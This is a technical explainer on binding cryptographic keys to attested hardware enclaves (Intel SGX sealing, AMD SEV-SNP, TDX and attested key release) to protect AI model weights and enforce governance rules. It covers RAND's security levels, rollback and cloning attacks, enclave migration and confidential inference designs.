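# Binding Cryptographic Keys to Attested Enclaves for AI Governance

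## What it means to bind a key to an enclave

Binding a cryptographic key to an enclave means the key works only inside a hardware-isolated part of a computer, and only while that part runs approved software. Cloud customers use the technique to hide data from the companies that host it. AI developers, auditors and treaty designers want it because it offers some control over a model that runs on somebody else's machine.

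A developer may have its model running on a rented server, or on site at a bank that insists on keeping its data in the building, without fully trusting whoever runs the machine. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, are stored on disk in encrypted form. Encryption leaves the developer with a much smaller secret to protect, since the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes and a 256-bit key takes up 32 bytes. But an operator who already holds the encrypted file needs only the key to obtain the model. Using it then requires little else. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), lists the computing power to run the model, which at the time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), and the model's architecture, which a thief might work out from the weights.

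The developer also can't keep the key only on its own machines, because the server's processor needs the unencrypted values of the weights to do the arithmetic that runs the model. Methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic. The server therefore has to be able to use the key without the operator obtaining it.

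### The enclave and its attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the machine's operator and operating system are not meant to read. It may hold one program or a whole virtual machine. One example is SEV-SNP, AMD's version for virtual machines, which *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains from the hardware up. A small separate processor on the AMD chip starts before the main cores do. It generates a fresh encryption key for each virtual machine and loads that key directly into the memory controller, which encrypts whatever the virtual machine writes to memory. The hypervisor, the software with which a cloud company manages its virtual machines, can pause or kill the enclave, but it gets only ciphertext if it copies the enclave's memory.

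A remote developer still cannot tell a real enclave from a program imitating one. So as the chip loads the virtual machine, it computes a measurement, which is a 384-bit cryptographic hash of the initial contents that changes if the software differs at all. On request, the chip produces an attestation, a report containing this measurement and signed with the chip's attestation key. The chip derives this secret key from fuses that AMD set during manufacture.

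A signature means little unless the reader knows whose key made it. AMD therefore signs a statement, called a certificate, that each chip's attestation key belongs to a genuine AMD processor. The key that signs this certificate has its own certificate, and this chain of certificates ends at a root key that everyone has to accept on AMD's word.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, has a vendor-neutral vocabulary for the parties. The *attester* is the enclave and its hardware, which together produce the report. The *verifier* checks the signature, follows the certificates up to the chip maker, and compares the measurement and firmware version with the values it expects. The *relying party* acts on the result, for instance by handing over a key. One organisation often acts as both verifier and relying party, but the two roles are worth keeping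 apart because anyone who can edit the verifier's list of expected values can, in practice, change which software may run.

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. If someone loads an image with a back door, the chip will still measure it correctly and the signature will be valid. The list of approved measurements is therefore useful only if someone has read the source code and can rebuild the program from it to get the same hash. The measurement also covers only the enclave's initial state, so it does not change if an attacker exploits a bug after launch.

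### Two ways to bind the key

With *sealing*, the chip makes the key itself. In simplified form,

K = F(s, m)

where s is a secret inside the chip, m is the enclave's identity (in the strictest case its measurement) and F is a one-way function. The same program on the same chip gets the same K after every restart. A changed program, or the same program on another chip, gets an unrelated key. The enclave encrypts its data with K before writing it to disk, as programs do on Intel's SGX, an early and much-studied enclave design.

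Nobody transmits or stores K, so it exists in the clear only inside the processor and the enclave, while in use. This leaves few things to trust: the chip maker, who must have made s unguessable and kept no copy, and the enclave's own code, which could leak the key or the data. But if m is the exact measurement, a security patch changes it, and the new version cannot open the old version's files. K is also lost if the processor fails.

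Sealing also does not help get the weights onto the server, because the developer does not know K and so cannot encrypt them with it.

*Attested key release* solves the delivery problem. The developer encrypts the weights with a key it chooses and stores that key in a key management service (KMS), also called a key broker. When the server starts, the exchange runs roughly as follows.

1. The enclave generates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and asks the hardware for an attestation that includes a hash of the public one.
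2. It sends the attestation and the public key to the KMS.
3. The KMS, or a verifier working for it, checks the attestation against a release policy, the list of conditions such as accepted measurements and minimum firmware versions.
4. If the check passes, the KMS encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it back. The operator carries the message but cannot read it.
5. The enclave recovers the weight key and decrypts the weights in its protected memory.

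Without the public key in step 1, an operator could start a genuine enclave, copy its attestation, and have the KMS send the weight key somewhere else. NVIDIA describes this kind of key release for AI models, and says model providers have most reason to fear theft by the infrastructure's owner.

Here the key exists unencrypted in at least two places, the KMS and the enclave. The developer must trust everything that sealing requires it to trust, plus the KMS, its administrators and anyone who can edit the policy. In exchange, the developer can approve a new software version by adding its measurement to the policy, or refuse machines with vulnerable firmware. If a server fails, another enclave can request the same key. Refusal affects only future requests, so an enclave that already has the key keeps it until the enclave shuts down or its software discards the key.

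Pattern Labs and Anthropic also mention a variant between the two, in which the enclave generates the encryption key and never releases it. No KMS then holds a copy, so someone has to plan for the enclave failing.

### What the standard threat model covers

AMD designed SEV-SNP on the assumption that the hypervisor is hostile. Asad and colleagues describe an attacker who can read and write any of the host's memory, rearrange the tables that map the enclave's memory, inject interrupts, and take snapshots of the enclave at will. These abilities would completely compromise an ordinary virtual machine, but an attacker who reads an enclave's memory should get ciphertext, and the hardware should detect any tampering with the contents. The same protection applies against a rogue employee with administrator rights, a compromised host operating system, and another customer on the same server. Other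 manufacturers' enclaves have broadly the same threat model, though they differ in detail.

The threat model excludes active physical tampering. Someone who has the running machine and the right equipment can tap the memory bus, disturb the chip's voltage or open the package, and researchers have used physical access to break current enclaves and extract attestation keys. A public cloud customer who uses an enclave to avoid trusting the cloud company's hypervisor must therefore still trust that company not to tamper with the hardware. That may be reasonable for a large cloud provider with a reputation to lose. But AI governance also has to deal with customers who want to steal a model running on their own premises and states that want to escape a treaty, and trusting them with the hardware is much less reasonable.

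The model also excludes flaws in the approved software and a dishonest or careless chip maker, and enclaves only partly close side channels (leaks through timing or shared caches). A customer who adopts enclaves replaces a little trust in many parties with a great deal of trust in the chip maker. That may be unacceptable between rival states. A working paper on treaty verification, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, proposes a design in which no digital component needs to be trusted by both sides.

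Enclaves do not guarantee availability either, since the operator can cut the power. This need not undermine governance. Suppose the server must log every query, and the logging code is part of the measured software. If the operator refuses to run that software, the KMS withholds the key and the model does not run. The rule holds as long as the approved software has no vulnerability and no copy of the key or the weights exists elsewhere.

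### Why AI governance wants bound keys

Part of the appeal is that developers want to restrict access to model weights within their own organizations. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety strategy, proposes limiting how many people can access model weights on their own authority. Pattern Labs and Anthropic go further, suggesting that the owner of a dangerous model may want to have no direct access to its weights from the start of training.

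Regulators have a different problem because they rely on what companies report about their own computing, as Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. They would like hardware to verify those reports. Ansari rates 20 proposed mechanisms and finds that those most needed for verifying a treaty are the least mature. He argues that tamper-evident hardware, which shows an inspector that somebody has interfered with it, is a more sensible goal than tamper-proof hardware. That seems right for metering and logging, but tamper evidence is less useful for a key that protects model weights, because detecting a theft does not recover the weights.

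RAND's 2024 report is the usual benchmark for protecting weights. It draws on interviews with 32 experts and defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. Security Level 4 (SL4) should stop most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, including many intelligence agencies. SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

At SL4, RAND calls for enclaves "when available" and attaches conditions:

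- The enclave must resist physical attack, which the GPU enclaves of the time did not.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the enclave and exist nowhere else.
- The enclave may run only signed code that someone has specified and audited in advance, and that code may output the model's answers but never the weights or the key.

Read literally, the condition on the key rules out ordinary attested key release, because the KMS holds a copy of the key outside the enclave that runs the model.

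SL5 allows the weights to be kept either in a completely isolated network or in a new kind of device modelled on the hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which certificate authorities keep their most valuable keys. The device would hold both the weights and their key, and its circuits would permit only inference and limited fine-tuning. RAND adds an "irrecoverable key policy", which rules out alternative access and retrieval systems, so whoever loses the key permanently loses the data. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 "currently not possible".

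These levels are based on expert judgement. Nearly all the experts agreed that confidential computing matters, but they disagreed about the top two levels. Their opinions ranged from thinking SL3 would be enough against everyone to thinking no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

Later work has left the 2024 requirements standing and added to them. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, extend RAND's scheme to research know-how and keep the weight levels as the base. The most detailed addition is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI laboratories and security specialists. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, put the protection in the AI accelerator itself. Each chip would have its own key store that the host computer cannot reach, an identity key from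 the factory, protection against tampering, and a check that refuses unsigned code. They also ask for a defence against attacks that chain together individually approved operations to smuggle data out, which is the gap between approved and safe software in another form. (Their "Weight Enclave" is an isolated network inside one facility, not an enclave in the hardware sense.)

Current chips do not meet the draft's requirements. NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators, for example, depend on an enclave in the server's main processor for memory isolation and code checks, and commercial threat models still exclude physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time for their target of 2028 or 2029.

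RAND has changed its view of what is feasible more than it has changed its requirements. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes SL5 facilities for running trained models and concludes that builders could start today with proven technology. The design relies on strict partitioning, one-way data links and mathematical proofs about critical components. Its users would have to accept fixed software, little connectivity and restricted physical access. RAND recommends detailed design and prototyping as the next step, so the conclusion rests on engineering analysis and not yet on a working centre.

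RAND's irrecoverable key and the cloud customer's replaceable one are opposite answers to the same problem, and neither is right for every use. Four questions bring out such differences between one scheme and another:

- **How is the key bound?** The chip may derive it, a service may release it, or the enclave may generate it, and each choice decides where a copy exists in the clear.
- **Who can change the rule?** Someone approves new measurements, and that person or body can approve a program that leaks the key.
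- **How is the key rotated?** After a patch or a suspected leak, a new key has to replace the old one, and anyone who kept the old key can still open whatever it encrypted.
- **How is the key recovered?** Chips fail, and any route by which an honest owner regains a lost key is a route that a thief can try.

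## Intel SGX: a key derived from one chip and one program

Sealing on Intel's SGX is the simplest case of a bound key because the key is never sent between machines. When an enclave needs to save data to disk, it executes the processor instruction EGETKEY. The processor computes a 128-bit key and writes it into the enclave's protected memory. After encrypting the data, the enclave can erase the key because the same request will produce it again. Software outside an enclave cannot execute EGETKEY, so an operator who copies the encrypted file has no way to request the key.

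An AI developer might use sealing on a rented server to store a usage log, a query quota, or a model key received earlier over the network.

### What goes into the key

Intel (2023) gives the derivation step by step in the developer's manual for its processors. Apart from a few optional fields, it is

K = F(s, d, p, v, c, o, a, i)

where F is a one-way function built from the AES cipher. Each input ties the key to something different.

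| Input | What it ties the key to |
|---|---|
| s: a secret in the chip's fuses | One processor |
| d: the hash of the program (MRENCLAVE) or of its signer's public key (MRSIGNER) | One exact build, or the programs that one party signs |
| p: product ID | One of the signer's products |
| v: the program's security version number | A patch level of the program |
| c: the processor's security version number | A patch level of the processor's own code |
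| o: owner value | One period of ownership of the machine |
| a: launch attributes | The mode in which the enclave runs |
| i: key ID | One use, such as a single file |

The processor takes the secret, the two hashes and the product ID from its own records, which the program cannot alter. The enclave chooses the key ID freely. It may also specify an older version number for itself or the processor, but never a newer one.

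Intel's introduction to sealing for developers (2016) says that the factory stores several keys in each chip and that Intel does not know the one used for sealing, the fuse secret s. Customers have to take this on trust, but the manual does show that Intel does not need to know s, because a chip proves that it is genuine with a separate key that is not derived from s.

The processor's version number reflects its microcode, the internal code that Intel patches when researchers find flaws. After a patch, an enclave can still request the key for the earlier version if it saved that version number next to the file. If somebody reinstalls the old microcode, the processor will no longer produce keys for the newer version.

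Changing the owner value changes every seal key on the chip, and restoring it brings the old keys back. Intel's designers, Anati, Gueron and colleagues, meant it for an owner who sells a computer or sends it away for repair, as they explain in *Innovative Technology for CPU Based Attestation and Sealing*. In AI governance, the owner may be the party under supervision, who could change the value at any time to stop an enclave from decrypting its files but could not read the files by doing so.

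The debug flag is the most important launch attribute. SGX lets a debugger read the memory of an enclave that starts in debug mode. If the key derivation didn't include the flag, an operator could start the approved program in debug mode, wait for it to request its key, and read the key from memory. The processor therefore always includes the flag, so a copy started in debug mode gets a different key that is useless to the operator.

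### The exact program or its signer

The choice of hash is the sealing policy, and it decides who can open the data later.

Under the exact-program policy, the processor derives the key using MRENCLAVE, the enclave's measurement, so even a security patch changes the key. Anati and colleagues recommend this policy for data that nobody should use after a vulnerability is discovered, such as a login credential that the service provider can cancel and reissue.

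Under the signer policy, the processor uses MRSIGNER, a hash of the developer's public key, to derive the seal key. Before release, the developer signs a certificate that contains this public key and the program's expected measurement. When the enclave loads, the processor checks the signature, compares the expected measurement with the actual one, and records the hash of the public key as MRSIGNER. Anyone can sign a program, but a different signing key produces a different MRSIGNER and therefore different seal keys. Later versions from the same developer can read the old data as long as they keep the product ID and do not lower the version number.

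The signer policy is more convenient, and Intel made it the default in the simplified sealing function of its development kit. A developer who gave the matter no thought has therefore allowed every later release to read the data. An auditor needs to look in the source code to see which policy the program requests. (A program can also request both hashes. The manual's pseudocode even accepts a request for neither, which would give the same key to any enclave on the chip with matching product ID and version number, whoever signed it.)

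This convenience also lets whoever holds the signing key read every sealed file. They can write a short program that opens the files and prints their contents, give it the right product ID and the highest possible version number, 65,535, and sign it. The processor will then give that program the keys. Raising the legitimate program's version number does not help, since a thief with the signing key can always match it.

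The malicious program still has to run on the chip that sealed the data, which protects a developer's customer as long as the developer and the machine's operator do not cooperate. This protection disappears when the developer also operates the machine. Suppose a regulator wants an AI developer's own servers to keep a usage log that the developer cannot falsify. Under the signer policy, the developer can sign a program that reads the log, rewrites it and seals it again. To prevent this, the regulator would need the exact-program policy or shared control of the signing key.

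### An upgrade from version 3 to version 4

Suppose a developer releases version 4 of a program that counts how often a model runs, to fix a flaw in version 3. The developer signs both versions with the same key, gives them the same product ID, and sets their security version numbers to 3 and 4. Under the exact-program policy, version 3 gets key E3 and version 4 gets key E4. Under the signer policy, there is one key for each security version number, labeled S0, S1 and so on.

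| | Exact-program policy | Signer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Version 3 can derive | E3 | S0 to S3 |
| Version 4 can derive | E4 | S0 to S4 |

Under the signer policy the upgrade goes as follows.

1. Version 4 reads the unencrypted header of the old file, where version 3 noted its version number, the processor's patch level and the key ID.
2. It requests the key for version number 3. Because 3 is no higher than its own number, the processor returns S3, and version 4 decrypts the data.
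3. It requests the key for version number 4, gets S4, and encrypts the data again.
4. It writes the new file and asks the operating system to delete the old one.

To open the new file, version 3 would have to request the key for version number 4. The processor compares the requested number with the one it recorded when version 3 loaded. Because 4 is higher, it returns an error and leaves the output memory unchanged. Version 3 can still get S3, but the version number is an input to a one-way function, so knowing S3 does not help anyone compute S4.

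The old file remains a weak point because the operator controls the disk and may have kept a copy. Version 3 can still open that copy, so an attacker can run version 3 again, exploit the flaw and read what the file contained. Re-sealing protects only what version 4 writes from then on. If the old file held a model key or a password, the developer has to replace that secret.

The scheme also depends on the developer raising the security version number. Anati and colleagues stress that this number is separate from the ordinary product version, and that several releases with different features may share one number if they are equally secure. If the developer shipped version 4 but left the number at 3, version 3 could read everything version 4 seals.

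Under the exact-program policy, version 4 cannot derive E3, whatever it requests, because the processor supplies the hash. It can read the data only if version 3 transfers them. Version 3 can do so because both versions can run on the same machine, and SGX lets two enclaves on one chip authenticate each other. Each enclave requests a report on itself from the processor, with an authentication code that only the processor and the receiving enclave can compute. The enclaves attach public keys to the reports and use them to agree on a shared secret. Version 3 then uses that secret to encrypt the data for version 4.

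But the developer had to build this export routine into version 3 before version 4 existed, so version 3 cannot contain version 4's hash and needs another rule for recognising a legitimate successor. The easiest rule is to accept any program the developer has signed, which restores the signer's power through software. A stricter rule could also require an auditor's signature. The exact-program policy is therefore useful to a regulator mostly because it forces the developer to write the succession rule in code that others can inspect.

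### When the chip fails

A sealed file opens only on the processor that sealed it, so a backup does not help if that processor fails or a cloud company restarts the program on a different server.

SGX's designers intended anything important in a sealed file to have another copy elsewhere. In the life cycle that Anati and colleagues describe, a program ships without secrets, proves its identity to a service provider by attestation, and receives its secrets over the network. It then seals them locally so that it doesn't have to contact the provider at every start. If the chip fails, the provider sends the secrets to another one.

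This works for a model key that the developer also holds, but not for data that originates inside the enclave, such as a private key it generated or a log of its activity. Someone has to back up that data while the chip still works, either with another enclave or under a recovery key that several people hold jointly (threshold control).

### Rollback and cloning

Suppose a licence allows an enclave to answer 1,000 queries, and the enclave seals the number remaining to a file after each one. In a rollback attack, the operator copies the first file, lets the enclave count down to zero, shuts it down and puts the copy back. The restarted enclave derives the right key, finds the ciphertext intact and answers another 1,000 queries. In a cloning attack, the operator starts two enclaves from the same file at the same time, and each answers 1,000 queries.

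Neither attack breaks the encryption or reveals a secret. An intact ciphertext proves only that the enclave wrote the file at some point, so an old file passes the integrity check just as a new one does. The key can't be used to tell the two clones apart either, because they run the same program on the same chip and derive it from identical inputs.

SGX does prevent rollback of an enclave's memory while the enclave is running. When the operating system moves a page of enclave memory into ordinary memory, the processor records the page's version in a protected area and accepts only the latest version back. That area is part of working memory, so the record is lost when the power goes off. An enclave started afterward has nothing in its memory to compare the file with.

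The usual remedy is a *monotonic counter*, a stored number that can only go up. Before each save, the enclave increments the counter and includes the new value in the data it seals. After a restart, it compares the value in the file with the counter. If the file holds 41 and the counter is at 57, somebody has supplied an old file. Even without an attack, a power failure between the increment and the save leaves the file one behind the counter, so the designer must either lock out an honest user or accept a gap of one, which lets an attacker repeat one step.

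A counter detects a cloned enclave only after both copies are running. If two enclaves start from the same file, the counter has the expected value for both. It advances when the first one saves, but the second detects the mismatch only at its next check. Both answer queries until then. Preventing the second enclave from starting requires a mechanism that tracks running enclaves and limits their number.

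Wilde, Briongos and colleagues (2026) write in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* that counters also need hardware or firmware that the operator cannot reset, which commercial enclaves rarely offer. The alternative is to keep a record outside the machine. The developer's server can hold the latest counter value, and the enclave can request it at each start. ROTE (2017) and Nimble (2023) spread the record over a group of machines, so that rewinding one does not erase it. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) cites both systems but treats rollback as something a cloud application may legitimately need, and aims to make it secure and auditable. For instance, an honest operator might want to roll back a faulty update.

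An outside record suits AI governance well, since a developer or regulator usually wants reports from the machine anyway. But it requires a network connection, and whoever keeps the record can stop the enclave from starting.

### Moving sealed state to another machine

Migration makes cloning harder to prevent. If an enclave can send its state to a second server, the operator may try to keep the first copy running. Counters are also a problem because they are tied to the old machine. *Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes a system called TALOS that moves the counter's value with the rest of the state. The new enclave's hardware counter starts at zero, so TALOS adds the old value as an offset and the count continues from where it stopped. If the destination does not load the offset correctly, the process terminates.

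Wilde and colleagues address both updates and migration with a toolkit called Keyfort. They built it for RISC-V, an open processor design, with cars in mind, because a car's computer may wear out before its owner's subscriptions expire. They write that today the only way to update or migrate an enclave is to take its code, state and keys out in plaintext and load them again. That is too strong for updates on SGX, where the signer policy makes this unnecessary, but it fairly describes moving an SGX enclave's sealed files to another chip.

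On RISC-V, a small layer of trusted firmware called the *security monitor* creates and measures enclaves. Wilde and colleagues extended this monitor in about 750 lines of code. Intel builds the equivalent functions into the processor, where outsiders cannot change them.

About 160 of these lines deal with rollback and cloning. The monitor keeps the latest installed version number of each program in a replay-protected area that standard flash chips provide. It will not start an older version, and it starts a newer one only through the update procedure. It also counts running copies and allows one by default, although a program's developer can set a higher limit. The attestation includes this limit, so a remote verifier can check how many copies the monitor will permit. The monitor also gives each program monotonic counters that carry over when the program is updated. Using a counter added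 0.88% to 1.63% to the time needed to save or load 16 bytes, and less than 0.01% for a megabyte.

Another 50 lines of code provide trusted time, which Intel removed from SGX in 2020. A licence with a time limit needs this feature. The monitor reserves the timer for itself, so the operating system cannot set it. An enclave can read the time since the device last restarted, or the processor time it has used since it was created. Reading the processor time takes about seven microseconds. Neither clock gives a calendar date, so an enclave that must stop working on 1 March needs to get the date from outside.

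The largest part moves an enclave between machines:

1. An authorised party tells the destination's monitor to expect the program. The destination creates an enclave with the same measurement, and its monitor keeps this enclave inactive.
2. The old enclave obtains a one-time transport key from its monitor, encrypts its state and stops accepting input.
3. The old monitor pauses the old enclave. The new monitor activates the new one, which obtains the same transport key and decrypts the state.
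4. The new enclave confirms that it has the state. The old monitor destroys the old enclave, and only then does the new one accept input.

The transport key is k = H(t, m₁, m₂), where H is a hash function, t is a secret the two monitors share for this session, and m₁ and m₂ are the measurements of the two enclaves. A different program therefore gets a different key. If the party restarts after a failed attempt, t changes, so nobody can use the abandoned ciphertext to restore an outdated state. For an update, both enclaves are on one machine, t is random, and the monitor checks that the new program has the same software ID and a higher version number.

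If the network loses a message near the end of step 4, both enclaves may end up stopped, and the old monitor raises an alarm. Wilde and colleagues considered destroying the old enclave later, which would allow automatic recovery, but both enclaves might then run for a short time. They chose to risk an outage rather than a clone, which seems right for a model licence or a quota.

The researchers timed Keyfort on small 1.5 GHz development boards. To time migrations, they connected two boards over a network with a delay of about 30 milliseconds.

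| Operation | Size of state | Total time | Enclave unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | Up to 16 KB | 0.6–0.7 s | Under 10 ms |
| Update | 1 MB | 3.5 s | 2.9 s |
| Migration | Up to 16 KB | 1.3–1.5 s | Under 0.7 s |
| Migration | 1 MB | 4.5 s | 3.7 s |

Heavy background load raised the total to as much as 6.4 seconds for large states. The figures exclude the time needed to set up encrypted connections, which Wilde and colleagues put at 0.1 to 0.2 seconds.

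The time needed grows in proportion to the size of the state, and at the board's rate, moving a terabyte of model weights would take more than a month. A server would be much faster, but it would not need to move the weights this way because they can be sent as an ordinary encrypted file. The protected state is the key to that file, a few counters and perhaps a hash of the log, which together fit easily into 16 KB.

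Keyfort leaves two problems unsolved. The source enclave has to be running to export its state, so migration cannot recover state from a chip that has already failed. Whoever holds the accepted signing keys can also still approve updates, so a vendor can issue a higher version that reads everything, as under Intel's signer policy. The security argument also assumes that nobody can compromise the hardware or the monitor, so although Wilde and colleagues consider attackers who physically possess the device, they assume those attackers cannot extract its keys.

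In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) proposes that models above a high threshold of training compute should run only in attested instances that nobody can duplicate without authorisation, and cites TALOS and Keyfort as part of the technical basis. Both systems show how to prevent an enclave from being cloned. They cannot control a model whose weights are already public, because anyone can run the unencrypted file on a machine without a security monitor. Gomes's paper is largely about such open-weight models, so the rule would have to either apply before release, to weights that exist outside the developer's premises only in encrypted form, or be enforced by nearly all capable hardware.

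### Derived keys for whole virtual machines

Cloud companies now mostly sell enclaves that hold an entire virtual machine, and sealing works differently there.

On AMD's SEV-SNP, a virtual machine can request a derived key from the chip's security processor, over the same encrypted channel that carries its attestation requests. It selects which fields go into the derivation: its measurement, its security version number, the firmware version, its launch policy and two identifiers assigned by its owner. As on SGX, it can name an older version but not a newer one. The list contains no hash of the signer's key, so a virtual machine that leaves out its measurement shares the derived key with any other on that chip whose remaining fields match. The virtual machine also chooses the root key for the derivation. It can use the chip's attestation key, which changes with the firmware version, or a key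 supplied by a designated migration agent, which lets it derive the same key after moving to a new server.

Intel's counterpart, TDX, has no native sealed storage in version 1.5, but version 2.0 will add a call for it, TDG.MR.KEY.GET, according to Cocoon's *Persistent Key Derivation (Seal Protocol)*. Cocoon is a confidential-computing project that handles payments on the TON blockchain. It is unclear whether customers can use the TDX 2.0 call yet. Intel's index of TDX documents, which includes a base specification from May 2026, describes version 2.0 as an extension for attached devices and lists no separate specification for sealing. Intel does specify how to migrate a whole TDX virtual machine, running or stopped, through a cloud that the customer does not trust.

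In the meantime developers borrow sealing from SGX, which can run on the same processor. In Cocoon's design, the virtual machine sends a hardware report to a small SGX enclave on the host. Only the same physical processor can check the authentication code on this report, so a successful check proves that the two share a chip. The SGX enclave then computes

K = SHA-256(seal key, TDX measurements, TDX firmware level, name of the key)

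and returns K in encrypted form. The virtual machine has to verify the measurement of the SGX enclave before using K, since the host could otherwise substitute a program that skips the check. *Loose SEAL*, a proposal on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, also uses an SGX helper. The helper stores nothing and returns the same key whenever the same application asks.

An SGX enclave can request the key for an earlier patch level, but Cocoon's workaround lacks this ability because it mixes the current TDX firmware level directly into the hash. A firmware patch therefore changes K, and the virtual machine cannot open its old disk unless somebody moved the data before the patch. A new software image has the same effect, as under SGX's exact-program policy.

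Cocoon accepts that K disappears for good when the processor fails. Its payment channels have a timeout after which the parties can recover their money without the key. For the machines that do the computing, it suggests that their owner could keep a copy of the key. This allows recovery, but it also lets the owner read whatever the key protects.

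## Confidential inference: releasing the key to model weights only to an approved server

*Confidential inference* relies on attested key release because sealing cannot deliver a model to someone else's server. The enclave that receives the key to the weights can also protect users' prompts and the model's responses.

The white paper that Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic published in June 2025 sets out a reference design involving the model's owner, the users who send data to the model, and the service provider that runs the machines. Each party assumes the other two might steal from it.

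### From an encrypted file to a running model

The developer starts with *envelope encryption*, which means encrypting the weights with one key and then encrypting that key with another. It picks a random data key D and uses it to encrypt the weights W. The KMS then encrypts D with a wrapping key K, which never leaves the KMS. This produces two files:

C = Enc(D, W), which is about as large as the model

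R = Enc(K, D), which takes up a few dozen bytes

The encrypted weights and the encrypted data key D can both go into ordinary cloud storage, because a thief who takes them still needs the key K to decrypt D. The key management service (KMS) only has to decrypt D, not terabytes of weights. An enclave that leaks D exposes only the files encrypted with D, not every model whose data key is encrypted with K.

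When a server starts, it obtains the data key by attested key release, with an extra step to unwrap R.

1. A program on the host, which the service provider controls, starts the enclave and opens a tunnel to it. The enclave has no other connection to the outside.
2. The enclave copies in C and R through the tunnel.
3. It opens an encrypted connection to the KMS and sends R, together with an attestation that includes its one-time public key.
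4. If the attestation satisfies the release policy, the KMS decrypts R with K and returns D encrypted with that public key. The enclave can then decrypt the weights.

If an operator recorded an old attestation and sent it again, the KMS would encrypt D with a public key whose private half was lost when the old enclave shut down, so the operator could not decrypt the reply. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, a more recent version of the exchange, adds a random number that the verifier chooses and the enclave must include in its evidence. This proves that the attestation is fresh, so an operator cannot present last month's firmware as current. The verifier also rejects a machine with disabled security features, a revoked certificate or a GPU in an unapproved state.

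The enclave program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it. It is a general-purpose loader that can decrypt and run many different models, so it rarely has to change. But an auditor cannot tell from the loader's measurement which model is running. The loader would also have to report a hash of the weights.

### Extending the boundary to the GPU

At the end of step 4, the weights are in the main processor's protected memory, but a separate device, the GPU, does most of the arithmetic. The operator controls the connection between the two, and might also use the GPU's debugging features to dump its memory.

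The simplest remedy in principle is for the KMS to release D directly to the GPU after checking the GPU's own attestation. The main processor would then only forward encrypted data and would not need an enclave.

Current services use two enclaves instead, one on the processor and one on the GPU. The processor's enclave decrypts the weights, encrypts them again with a key it shares with the GPU, and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory. *Confidential Computing Primer*, by the Canadian AI developer Cohere, describes this arrangement for the company's own service, which uses NVIDIA GPUs. The two devices set up their shared key with SPDM, a standard protocol for authenticating hardware components. The KMS has to check evidence from both devices, since a genuine processor enclave could otherwise pass the weights to a GPU in debug mode.

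If the GPU has no enclave features, the developer can attach it to the processor's enclave and block all other access to the GPU. Data then travel unencrypted between the enclave and the GPU, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this setup is not completely secure.

Anthropic's research post *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a version of this approach. A small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and appears to the rest of the server as a "virtual accelerator". Most of the server's software changes often, but it never handles unencrypted weights, so a bug there should not expose them. Anthropic writes that methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator are not yet well established, and that it will meanwhile rely on its compute providers to secure the data centre and the hypervisor. This version therefore protects the weights from someone who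 hacks the inference server, but not from a dishonest cloud provider.

A large model may not fit on one server. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 2 TB. An NVIDIA H200 GPU has 141 GB of memory, so the model needs at least 15 of them, and a standard server has eight. The servers sharing the model would have to attest to one another and encrypt the traffic between them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat the accelerator as a single device and do not cover the links between accelerators.

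Products have only begun to fill this gap. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its confidential-container design list platforms that include single H100 and H200 GPUs, and groups of H100s in a mode called Protected PCIe. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory in total, enough for the trillion-parameter model only if the developer compressed each weight to about 5 bits.

### Where the KMS runs

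Whoever controls the KMS can decrypt the weights, whatever the enclave does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to put it.

| Where the KMS runs | Who could decrypt the weights, apart from the approved enclave | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| At the cloud provider, in the developer's account | The provider, the account's administrators, and anyone who takes over either | The developer must trust the company it wants protection from |
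| On the developer's own machine | The developer's KMS administrators, and anyone who breaks into that machine | The developer must build a secure KMS that checks attestations correctly |
| Inside the enclave | Nobody, if the approved code has no way to release the key | The key is easy to lose, and the developer must still build a secure KMS |

The cloud provider's KMS is the most convenient option because it may already be able to check attestations from the provider's own enclaves. But the provider has physical and network access to it. If the developer adopted enclaves to avoid trusting the provider with its weights, using the provider's KMS defeats that purpose.

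Using the developer's own KMS removes the provider from the list, but it adds a connection over an outside network, and checking attestations is easy to get wrong. If the KMS validates the attestation's signature incorrectly, an attacker can replace the approved enclave with a malicious one and still receive the key.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also write that a developer's own KMS eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the policy. That seems too strong. Such a KMS removes the risk from a hijacked cloud account, but the developer's administrators, or anyone who steals their credentials, can still change the policy.

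### Who can edit the release policy

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers an isolated virtual machine called a Nitro Enclave, and its KMS can make decryption depend on that enclave's attestation. The first example policy in AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* has three parts:

- **Who may ask:** software that has been given the role "data-processing".
- **What it may do:** decrypt data, and carry out a few related operations such as generating a data key.
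- **On what condition:** the attestation must contain one particular hash of the enclave's image. The policy gives this as `kms:RecipientAttestation:ImageSha384`, followed by the hash.

The KMS refuses any request without a valid attestation. AWS also records the hash in its activity log, so the developer can see which image made each request.

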